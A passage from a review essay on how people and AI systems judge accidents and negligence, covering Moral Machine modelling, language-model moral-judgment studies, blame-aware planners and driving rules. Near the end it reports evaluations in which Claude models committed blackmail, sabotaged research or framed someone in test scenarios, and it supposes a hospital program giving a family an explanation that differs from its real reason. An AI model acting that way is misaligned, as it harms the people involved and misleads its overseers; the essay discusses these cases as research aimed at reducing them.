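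P(swerve) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U))

where U is the value of those saved by swerving minus the value of those saved by staying. If the two groups are equally valuable, the chance is 50%. If U is 1, it is 73%.

People have different weights, but a visitor typically answers only 13 questions, which is too few to estimate 18 weights reliably. Kim and colleagues therefore used a hierarchical Bayesian model. They assumed that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country, and estimated the group's and the individual's weights together. A person's estimated weights differ from the group average only as far as their answers justify. The model also estimates which weights are correlated, so evidence that someone strongly favours infants can raise the estimate of how much they favour pregnant women.

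To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to eight answers from each person and predicted the other five. Predictions improved as they added more people, up to 128. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's. People also took longer to answer when the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. This is good evidence for the model because the researchers had not used response times to fit it.

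The same approach could be useful for predicting judgments of accidents, since some people punish an unlucky agent more than a lucky one and others do not. A hierarchical model might infer which kind of judge someone is from a few ratings.

#### Using a neural network to find what a simple model misses

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used about 15 million Moral Machine answers to improve a model that people can understand. Their starting model gave each type of character a value and subtracted a penalty if saving a group meant swerving or if its members were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network on the same answers, with over 3,000 parameters compared with the simple model's 22. The network predicted slightly better, so the simple model had to be missing some pattern in the answers.

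The simple model's biggest errors are an unreliable guide to what it is missing, because in such a large data set they are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 people let the car kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas only 11% to 26% did so. The simple model predicted 12% for the first dilemma and the network predicted 17%, so the fault probably lay in the data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for cases where the simple model disagreed with the network.

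Many of these cases involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. The penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together exceeded the difference in value between a human and an animal, so the model often predicted that people would let the human die, but most people saved the human. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, then repeated the process three more times.

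| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Values of lives only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values and penalties, after four rounds of additions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Looking up how most people answered each dilemma | 80.4% |

People given the same dilemma disagree, so a model that ignores who is answering can't do better than the last row. The additions to the starting model closed about a quarter of the gap between it and this limit.

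Two of the patterns Agrawal and colleagues found concern fault. People were more forgiving of illegal crossing by children alone than by children with an adult. In a new experiment, this effect appeared in three of the four comparisons where it was expected. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that children may not know they are doing wrong, which fits the role of capacity in the Path Model. The other pattern appeared when nothing indicated whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. If the pedestrian in the car's path was someone people were less inclined to save, such as a man rather than a woman, they treated him almost as if he were crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that people made whichever assumption about legality justified their choice, much as Alicke's theory of blame validation would predict.

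Even so, these choices are poor evidence about negligence. The brakes have already failed and the respondent knows exactly who will die in either case, so nobody in the story can take a precaution or has to estimate a risk. Respondents also choose what the car should do rather than rate how much anyone is to blame. A model could predict every choice correctly without implying anything about whether the owner should have had the brakes checked.

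Agrawal and colleagues' method would suit the study of negligence better than their data do, but it needs many human judgments. Their network predicted worse than the simple models when samples were small, and the leaf-pile studies had only a few hundred participants each.

### Text classifiers

Another early approach was to train a program to label short descriptions of conduct as moral or immoral. The Allen Institute for AI built one such system, Delphi, from crowdsourced moral judgments.

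High accuracy on this task can be misleading. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, a data set of short narratives, and found that they labelled 99.8% of the original items correctly. Fitzgerald then made a contrast set by editing items slightly so that the correct label changed. Edits of as few as three to five words reduced accuracy to as low as 51%, about chance for two equally common labels. Adding language that hinted at a particular label reduced accuracy to 77%.

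These edits changed what happened in the story, so the classifiers missed facts that matter. Negligence experiments often depend on edits just as small, such as changing one word so that Helen the waitress moves "carelessly" instead of "carefully".

### Matching people's answers and matching their reasons

A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing, and developers then train it further to give useful answers. It can rate a vignette without being trained specifically on moral judgments. Even if its ratings were close to people's, it might be responding to different facts than people do, as simpler models might. The blame ratings in this example are invented.

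| Version of Cynthia's drive | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, sticks | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Careful, children killed | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Careless, sticks | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Careless, children killed | 6 | 8 | 6 |

Model B's average rating is 3.5, the same as people's, and it matches them exactly when a careful driver hits sticks and when a careless one kills children. But its ratings depend only on the outcome. Model A rates every version too harshly, yet carelessness adds 5 points to its ratings and the deaths add 1, compared with 4 and 1 for people. Model A is therefore the better guide to what matters to people. A test with only careful drivers who hit sticks and careless drivers who kill would wrongly favour Model B.

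#### MoCa

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) designed a test that compares language models with people on their reasons as well as their answers. They collected 144 stories about what caused an outcome and 62 about whether an act was morally permissible from 24 cognitive science papers. Experts marked which factors were present in each story, such as whether the harm was avoidable. Twenty-five people then answered yes or no to each story's question.

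Nie and colleagues first compared overall answers, counting a story as ambiguous if people were split roughly evenly. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Delphi agreed on 22.6% of the moral stories. These scores are low. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have agreed with people on 47% of the moral stories, because people were split on 29 of the 62. GPT-4 was still much better than chance at telling a clear yes from a clear no.

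Nie and colleagues calculated how much more often people or a model answered yes to stories with a given feature than to stories without it. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal, and abnormality had an even larger effect on one version of GPT-3.5. People generally find harm more permissible as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model showed a clear preference either way. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people in objecting more to harm inflicted by personal force, such as pushing.

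After seeing a few examples, another version of GPT-3.5 could identify these features with 86% accuracy in causal stories and 71% in moral stories. The models were therefore not simply failing to notice the features, and a model can recognise that a harm was avoidable without giving that fact the same weight as people do.

The comparison of factors is limited because stories from different papers also differ in many other ways. If most stories about avoidable harm also involve pushing someone, either factor could explain a difference in answers. The moral stories also do not vary care or foreseeability. The closest factor is whether the agent was aware of something relevant, which varies in some of the causal stories.

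#### Generating the stories

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating every version of a story from the same template. They started with diagrams of what causes what and had GPT-4 fill in the details. A program then assembled eight versions of each story, varying whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it was avoidable, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. This produced 400 items from 50 scenarios.

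GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and 100 people rated ten of the scenarios. Both models and the people rated an act as less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference. GPT-4 had shown no clear preference between means and side effects in MoCa, so whether a model seems to weigh a factor as people do can depend on the stories used to test it.

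The harm in these stories is not accidental. In one, an architect named Noor renovates a park, knowing that residents won't be able to use it during the work. But researchers could write similar templates for accidents, with slots for what the agent knew, which precaution she skipped and the outcome. They would have to check the resulting stories, since GPT-4 had trouble distinguishing means from side effects and needed supervision at that step.

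### Verdicts that change when the facts do not

Fitzgerald changed the facts and checked whether the label changed too. Researchers can also keep the facts the same and check whether a model's verdict stays the same.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was in the wrong. They gave original and rewritten posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is hardly more than chance variation, since the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when they judged the same text repeatedly. Retelling the story in the third person, or in a first-person style without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%.

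How the researchers asked for a verdict mattered even more. In a smaller sample, they asked for an explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave the story with no instructions. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same in all three formats.

Some of the models' sensitivity to viewpoint may match how people judge. People could well judge a driver's own account of a crash differently from a neutral report, because the way she tells it is a clue to what she was thinking. This defence is less plausible for verdicts that change with the position of the instructions. Verdicts were also least stable in stories where nobody was at fault, which is a reason for caution in using these models to judge blameless accidents.

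Other irrelevant details also affect models' judgments. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with 550 sentences, each written in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun. These changes shifted judgments of fairness in six families of models, including GPT, Grok and DeepSeek.

#### Anger

According to Alicke, people who are upset by an accident look for reasons to blame someone. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues studied whether something similar happens in language models, mainly using a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3. They induced emotions either by prompting the model to simulate a feeling or by adding a pattern associated with that emotion to its internal activity. With anger induced, Qwen3 assigned harsher punishments in stories about crimes and torts (civil wrongs, which include negligence),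 as angry people do.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study of seven models, induced emotions reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments, but the more capable models were less affected.

Neither result shows that blame validation occurs in a language model. A model told to be angry may simply reproduce written descriptions of how angry people behave, and Tak and colleagues found that such prompts often had exaggerated effects. A test of Alicke's theory would have to measure whether anger also makes the agent seem more careless, not only whether it leads to harsher punishment.

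### Similar ratings, different motives

*Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two groups of people, 867 in all. In the study's story, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Participants rated the doctor's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the ratings rose or fell when the doctor reported the fraud, for the first group of people and across the models.

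| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wish to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated the doctor favourably for reporting the fraud. But people did not think it showed any greater wish to help others, and they suspected the doctor of more hostility towards a colleague. Every model rated the doctor as more helpful for reporting, and most rated the doctor as little or no more hostile.

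The models' average character ratings in this comparison correlated with people's at .90 or higher. These correlations are limited evidence of agreement because each involves only four averages, one for each thing the doctor could do. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of .92 even though it rated staying silent and going to the newspaper almost the same.

Wu and Dreher's story involves no accident, but the same thing could happen with Cynthia. A model's blame rating for her might match people's while its negligence rating is quite different. The model would then probably mispredict people's judgments in any new story where serious negligence causes little harm or slight negligence causes great harm.

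### Responsibility without consequences

A model whose ratings match people's may still make different decisions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models a story about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B, unlike Patient A, has damaged his health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. The models came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven of them ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, making 19 configurations.

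People rated Patient B's responsibility for his behaviour at 4.42 out of 5 on average, and the models rated it at 4.43. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, while only 9.4% of answers from models in reasoning mode and 24.7% of answers from the others did. The models mostly chose to decide at random. They also rated favouring Patient A because of Patient B's behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

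The agreement about responsibility was also narrower than those two averages suggest. Models and people agreed almost perfectly about Patient B's responsibility for the behaviour, but models without reasoning held him less responsible than people did for his illness and for missing out on the kidney. When asked whether missing out was his "fault", all the models gave much lower ratings than people, who treated "fault" and "responsible" alike.

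Hosseini and colleagues think the models' random choices reflect a different principle of fairness, not a mistake. They also see no consensus that patients should lose priority because of how they have lived. But the difference is large if the aim is to predict people's choices. People also separate blame from punishment, as when they blame Cynthia for careless driving but let her off because she hit only sticks. A model might separate the two in different cases.

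#### Whether the patient could have known

The same study comes close to testing foreseeability. In one set of stories, Patient B either knew that his behaviour could damage his kidneys, did not know but could easily have found out, or did not know and had no easy way to find out. The models rated his responsibility and fault about the same in the first two cases and much lower in the third, which is roughly how a negligence standard works. Their ratings fell by about as much when someone had wrongly assured him that the behaviour was safe.

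People's ratings hardly changed between the three cases. This is surprising, because people in studies of willful ignorance blamed others less when information was hard to get. Participants may not have believed that anyone could be unaware that heavy drinking is unhealthy, or they may judge people differently for harming themselves than for harming others. Either way, it is too early to conclude that models generally give more weight to foreseeability than people do. The outcome also does not vary, since Patient B becomes ill in every version.

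### Carelessness and luck

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about negligence. Arbel repeated three experiments on ordinary people's legal judgments, including one about negligence, with models including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the sessions shared no memory, he could randomly assign each one a version of a story, as if it were a separate participant. He also told the models to play people of different ages, backgrounds and political views.

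In judging negligence, the models gave more weight to what other people usually do than to whether a precaution was worth its cost. Jaeger found the same in human participants in 2021. Arbel counts a model as aligned with people if changing a fact moves both sets of ratings in the same direction, even if by different amounts. Arbel found that the models exaggerated some effects and understated others, so they are more useful for finding out which facts matter than for estimating how much weight each should have in a formula.

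Many careless acts are omissions, such as not looking before driving into a pile of leaves. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* reports that models preferred causing harm by inaction to causing it by action, and that this omission bias was stronger in the models than in a sample of 285 Americans. The models were making or advising on decisions, not assigning blame. If the same bias affects how they judge others, they may be too lenient towards a driver who fails to look.

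The evidence about outcomes suggests that language models judge too harshly. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and other models of the time, including one on hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility. According to Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, the models showed a much larger hindsight effect than people did. Such a model would tend to overstate how foreseeable the deaths in the leaf pile were.

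Nakayashiki's own experiment tested 11 much newer models on routine tasks, such as sending invoices, that could be done with either of two tools. Records showed that one tool worked 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In some versions, the previous run had sensibly used the better tool, which happened to fail. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the full records, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant fact instead of the lesson.

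Six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, clearly showed this effect. The effect was small or absent in the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It was also much weaker when the records included a statement that failures were independent of one another, just as expert testimony about the risk weakened the outcome effect in the flood story. The rate fell from 11.6% to 7.5% when the model that wrote the lesson was told to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand. Choosing a tool is different from blaming someone, and some caution about the better tool was defensible where the cause of a failure was unclear from the records. Still, the experiment shows that bad luck can count against a sound decision in some current models.

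No published study appears to have tested current models on accidents that vary care, foreseeability and outcome together. Results for each factor separately are a poor substitute, because people's judgments also depend on how the factors combine. Wu and Dreher cite a comparison covering 156 experiments in psychology and management, in which language models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions between them, and often exaggerated effect sizes. Punishment for accidents depends heavily on one such interaction, between carelessness and harm. A model that responded to carelessness and to deaths separately could match both average effects and still recommend jail for too many careful drivers who caused deaths.

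## What could a model of accident judgments do inside an AI system?

A model of how people judge accidents could help an AI system choose safer actions, learn which precautions people expect, train on well-labelled cases and account for harm it has caused. Engineers have already built planners and driving rules around blame or due care. Most use their designers' definitions rather than ratings like the ones people gave Cynthia.

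### Choosing actions

A planner is a program that compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the lowest cost. It can count blame as one of the costs:

total cost of a plan = ordinary cost + λ × blame a reasonable observer would assign beforehand

Here λ (lambda) sets how much the system will give up to avoid blame. The system can calculate blame with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which takes the extra risk compared with a safer alternative and reduces it if that alternative is burdensome.

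Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital program is about to calculate a drug dose from a weight recorded a year ago. It can use the record or ask a nurse to weigh the patient, a delay that costs 1. In 4% of such cases the record is wrong enough to cause an overdose, and weighing catches 39 out of 40 of these errors. Weighing therefore lowers the risk from 0.040 to 0.001. If N, which determines how far costs count as an excuse, is 10, then

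blame for not weighing = (0.040 − 0.001) × (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.0351

The blame for weighing the patient is 0, because using the record is riskier. With λ at 1,000, the penalty is 35.1 for using the record and 1 for weighing, so the program has the patient weighed first. If a nurse weighed the patient yesterday, a new measurement might lower the risk by only 0.0001. The penalty for skipping it is then 0.09, which is less than the 1 for weighing, so the program uses the record.

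Designers would have to raise λ for more serious harms, because the blame formula ignores severity. If λ stands for the size of the loss and N is very large, the rule becomes the Hand formula. With a smaller N, the program counts the delay both as a burden and as an excuse, so it takes slightly fewer precautions than the Hand formula requires.

A system that already accounts for expected harm correctly gains little from this penalty. The reasonable observer is the useful part, because it can supply probabilities that differ from the program's own. If the program wrongly treats records as always accurate, it will calculate zero blame and never request a weighing. A penalty based on its own probabilities would even reward it for not checking whether a record is wrong. The probabilities have to come from outside the program, such as from a hospital audit of how often year-old weights are wrong.

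*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) describes a planner that avoids plans that might make it responsible for a bad outcome. In one example, a self-driving car reaches a junction without knowing whether a second car has already crossed. If both move at once, they collide, and each is passively responsible, meaning that it could have prevented the crash given what the other did. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent's plan rules out passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, the group will reach the goal whenever that is possible, even without communicating.

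However, such a plan may not exist. If the first car waits and then moves, the second might do the same, and they would still collide. The first car can rule out responsibility for a crash only by never moving, but it would then be responsible for failing to cross. This problem arises because the planner's method is based on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Parker and colleagues suggest adding probabilities in future work. They prove their results mathematically and only outline an implementation.

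*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) extends the idea to agents with several values. It argues that such agents should minimise their responsibility because doing so also minimises regret, but this is also a theoretical result.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, tested a blame penalty in simulation and on mobile robots. In their example, warehouse robots each do their own job well but together block a corridor that people need. A monitor calculates a penalty for the blockage, and another component divides it among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. The robots then plan again. They report that this reduced side effects in both settings.

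The formula's division of blame would probably strike people as unfair. Suppose the penalty is 10, the highest possible, and one robot could have prevented all of it while another could have prevented none. The formula assigns about 6.7 to the first and 3.3 to the second, because a rescaling step gives even a helpless robot a share. This may not matter for coordinating robots, but it makes the formula a poor model of human blame. The method also puts the robots' tasks first, so they reduce side effects only as far as their work allows. A hospital would want preventing overdoses to take priority over completing tasks.

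### A rule of due care for cars

Engineers can also write due care as a fixed rule that the system must obey. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, did this at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since one surrounded by traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it. The aim is for the car never to cause an accident. It follows five rules:

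1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Give right of way, and do not take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car must keep far enough back to stop if the car in front brakes suddenly. The smallest safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

or zero if this is negative. The symbols mean:

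- **v₁** and **v₂** are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- **ρ** (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- **a** is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- **b** is the least it will brake afterwards.
- **B** is the most the front car is assumed to brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the response time is 1.5 seconds, the distance is about 73 metres.

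The formula has separate terms for foreseeability and due care. B represents how hard the rear driver should expect the front car to brake, while ρ and b represent how promptly and firmly the rear driver should respond. If B were infinite, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and the safe distance in the first example would rise to about 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this too defensive for normal traffic and want regulators to set the values.

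When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must limit its acceleration during the response time and then brake at a rate of at least b. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B. If all drivers followed the full set of rules, there would be no accidents. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a later introduction to the model, makes clear that the safety proof for a car relies on other vehicles acting responsibly too.

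The proof does not show that people would agree with the model about who was careless. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the rules to match how humans interpret the law, and they argue for this with examples. If a car rolls backwards down a hill into the one behind, it is common sense that the rear driver is not at fault. An experiment could vary the distance and response time and ask people to rate blame.

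Regulators and industry have begun to standardise the assumptions behind such models. IEEE (2022), an engineering organisation, published a standard listing the minimum reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of automated driving systems must consider. The standard drew partly on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, according to Fierce Electronics' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*.

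*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presents a working program that combines responsibility with four other principles: reducing total risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally and capping the risk to any one person. The four principles cover the size and distribution of the risk, which the blame formula leaves out.

### Learning the numbers from past decisions

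In the hospital example, someone has to supply the probabilities and costs. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, learn them from records of past decisions. Each record lists the situation, what someone decided and, if known, what happened. The method has four steps:

1. **Learn the probabilities.** The program fits a compact diagram that gives the probability of every combination of facts. Users can exclude impossible combinations, such as a positive result from a test that nobody ran.
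2. **Estimate the effects of each decision.** The program compares what followed different decisions in the same kind of situation, then averages over all situations according to how common they are.
3. **Infer what people value.** It assumes that people choose an option in proportion to its expected utility, and finds the utilities that best explain their choices. Users can also enter utilities themselves.
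4. **Calculate blame.** It puts these numbers into Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula.

The second step works only if the records include whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. If doctors ordered a test mainly for patients who looked very ill, and nobody recorded how ill they looked, the test would seem to cause deaths.

Hammond and Belle tried the method on three data sets. The first had 100,000 synthetic lung cancer records, in which doctors choose whether to order a CT scan, a surgical examination of the chest or both. The examination is more accurate but can kill the patient. If the cancer has not spread, a false alarm from the scan can deprive the patient of the best treatment. For that outcome, the program assigned blame of 0.013 to doctors who relied only on the scan and 0.000 to those who relied only on the examination. When a patient died during diagnosis, it assigned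 no blame for skipping the examination, because the examination would only have increased the risk of death. The program can therefore account for the risks of gathering information.

The second data set had 7,446 records from a game in which players assign tasks to virtual workers. If people choose strategies in proportion to their utility, players should have more often used the strategies that made them happier. The records showed no clear sign of this. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may have misreported their strategies, or that the strategies made little difference to the result.

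The third contained 360 answers to trolley problems, in which switching the track worked only 60% of the time. The model's most likely choice matched the majority's in all 30 scenarios. When the chance that the chooser's family was on the side track rose from 30% to 60%, the blame for diverting the trolley towards them rose from 0.264 to 0.554.

These experiments show that a program can learn the inputs from data and calculate blame from them. Hammond and Belle did not test whether people would assign the same blame. They checked only that the scores were zero or higher where they expected, and they acknowledge that a proper test might need an extensive survey of human opinions.

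Assuming that choices reveal values is a particular problem for negligence. If busy nurses usually skip weighing patients, the program will infer that they care little about the benefits of weighing, and will then assign little blame for skipping it. But the nurses may still think they ought to weigh patients, and may blame a colleague who doesn't.

### Learning values from blame

Blame can reveal standards that people fail to meet themselves. Suppose hospital staff criticise the program for relying on a year-old weight but not for relying on a week-old one, even when no patient is harmed. They evidently expect patients to be weighed again after some interval between a week and a year. A program could infer that standard from the criticism, much as Davis and colleagues' model infers what happened from blame. They did not, however, use their model to train an AI system.

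Feedback based only on outcomes can mislead a program about risk. Suppose that skipping the weighing causes a serious overdose once in 10,000 cases, and that the program skips it 1,000 times. There is about a 90% chance that no overdose occurs, and the program then learns that weighing wastes time. If one overdose occurs, the observed rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the true risk. Skipping the weighing in many more cases would correct both errors, but it would also harm patients.

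Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar argument about test driving. Suppose a car has an average of one fatal accident per million hours. Their proof implies that the car has at least a 13% chance of completing a million hours without one, and the exact figure is about 37%. Showing that a car has only one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

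Training a system on human ratings instead of outcomes does not remove the effect of luck, because people's ratings also depend on the outcome. Developers could collect ratings before anyone knows how a case ended, or tell raters how large the risk was, which reduced the outcome effect in the flood experiments. They could also fit a model that includes the outcome as an input, then hold that input constant when using its predictions for training.

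The program should still take outcomes into account. An overdose is evidence that old records are more dangerous than the program estimated, so the program should raise its estimate of the risk. But the overdose provides little evidence of how much risk the staff consider acceptable. The program could learn the expected level of care from people's judgments of conduct.

### Structuring training data and tests

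To keep these lessons apart, developers could label each case by intention, foreseeability, care and outcome. Here are four versions of the hospital case:

| What the program does | Harm intended | Error foreseeable | Due care | Patient | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a year-old weight | No | Yes | No | Unharmed | Weigh first |
| Uses a year-old weight | No | Yes | No | Overdosed | Weigh first |
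| Has the patient weighed, but the scale has a hidden fault | No | No | Yes | Overdosed | Keep weighing, and repair the scale |
| Orders an overdose to free a bed, but a nurse stops it | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unharmed | Never do this |

If labels recorded only harm, the careless program in the first row would get the same label as the malicious program in the last row, and the careful program in the third row would be labeled a failure. The same cases can also serve as tests. A system is responding to luck if its advice about weighing changes between the first two rows.

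A test for carelessness must leave the system to notice the danger itself. Asking whether a weight recorded a year ago is reliable points out the problem, and thinking of the problem is the difficult part. The test should instead include the date of the record among many other details.

Developers of language models currently rely more on written principles and reasons than on labels like these. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes their values and character in 20,000 words. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how Anthropic uses it both to train Claude on example responses and to train Claude by rewarding good behaviour.

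Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether a model behaves better when its training examples include ethical reasons as well as good behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar cases in which an AI resisted the temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data reduced it to about 1%.

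Training on conversations in which an AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude wrote each one by drafting a dilemma based on part of the constitution, improving it, answering it and rewriting the answer to fit the constitution better. A model trained on the answers before that rewrite misbehaved 19% of the time. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

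Another Anthropic method, model spec midtraining, also teaches the reasons first. The model trains on documents that explain what a set of written principles requires and why, and then on examples of the right behaviour.

These results support teaching a system why a precaution matters, as well as showing it examples of someone taking one. Developers could use the same process to write dilemmas about whether to check a record or warn a colleague, with answers that explain what was foreseeable and how much care was reasonable. But Kutasov and colleagues tested deliberate wrongdoing, not accidents. Training that gives a model reasons to reject an option it is already considering, such as blackmail, might do little for a careless model that may never consider the danger.

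### Assigning responsibility and explaining what happened

After an accident, investigators need to know who could have prevented it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If they brake, the first car fails to stop 20% of the time and the second fails 60% of the time. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

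Mu and Najib calculate how likely a crash would have been if one or both cars had braked:

| Which cars brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Only the first | 20% |
| Only the second | 60% |
| Both | 12% |

They then divide responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages each car's contribution over the possible orders. The first car's failure to brake raises the risk from 12% to 60% if the second car brakes, and from 20% to 100% if it does not:

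first car: ½ × (0.60 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.20) = 0.64

second car: ½ × (0.20 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24

The shares add up to 0.88, because a 12% risk would have remained whatever the cars did. The first car is more responsible because its brakes would have worked better. People might disagree if the second car's owner had chosen to drive in snow on worn tyres, a decision the calculation leaves out because it starts at the junction. Mu and Najib do not claim to define moral responsibility, and their result is theoretical. They also show how to calculate stable strategies for agents that weigh responsibility against reward, which could bring the same measure into planning.

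Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, investigators would instead find the moment when the distance became unsafe and ask which car failed to respond properly. This gives a clearer answer than a numerical share, but only for situations the rules cover.

Both methods assign responsibility to the machine, but a court may need to decide whether its developer was negligent. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts look for evidence in the system's design, such as how robust its safeguards were and whether a human could oversee it. It compares developers to tugboat operators, who had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, whatever the industry custom. It argues that developers who have safety logs and risk assessments similarly have a duty to act on them. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", under which a developer would have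 to build in specific features that let users understand what the system knows and intends. Neither proposal is established law.

An explanation also has to make sense to the people who receive it. In 2013, Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord argued that moral machines therefore need folk concepts, the everyday ideas behind people's moral intuitions. A machine that makes moral judgments needs some account of free will, personhood and moral agency, but philosophers have not agreed on one and seem unlikely to. Bello and Bringsjord also doubted that a machine could both always do the right thing according to some general ethical theory and explain itself in terms people would understand. They proposed studying how ordinary people use these concepts and modelling the mental processes involved, rather than assuming an ideally rational agent.

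They started to do this with a program that simulates how people attribute mental states to others, and applied it to intuitions about the self and causal responsibility. Their results were preliminary. The objection to ideal rationality also applies to simulations of rational choice, which cannot explain why people blame someone for forgetting.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that human moral judgment reflects limited time, information and mental capacity, so a machine that imitates it may inherit those limits. They would rather build systems whose moral reasoning improves as their capacity grows. Their argument is about how a machine should decide, so it does not resolve Bello and Bringsjord's concern about explanations, which would remain even if the machine decided better than people do.

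A system might therefore make a decision by one standard and explain it by another. The hospital program could base its choice on expected harm, then tell a family that it had taken reasonable care. The family would understand this explanation, but it might not be the actual reason for the choice. As a safeguard, the program could record its risk estimates, the alternatives it compared and their drawbacks before it gives the dose. Investigators could then compare its explanation with a record made before anyone knew the outcome, and check its estimates against the information it should have used.

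## Should a machine copy these judgments, and whose?

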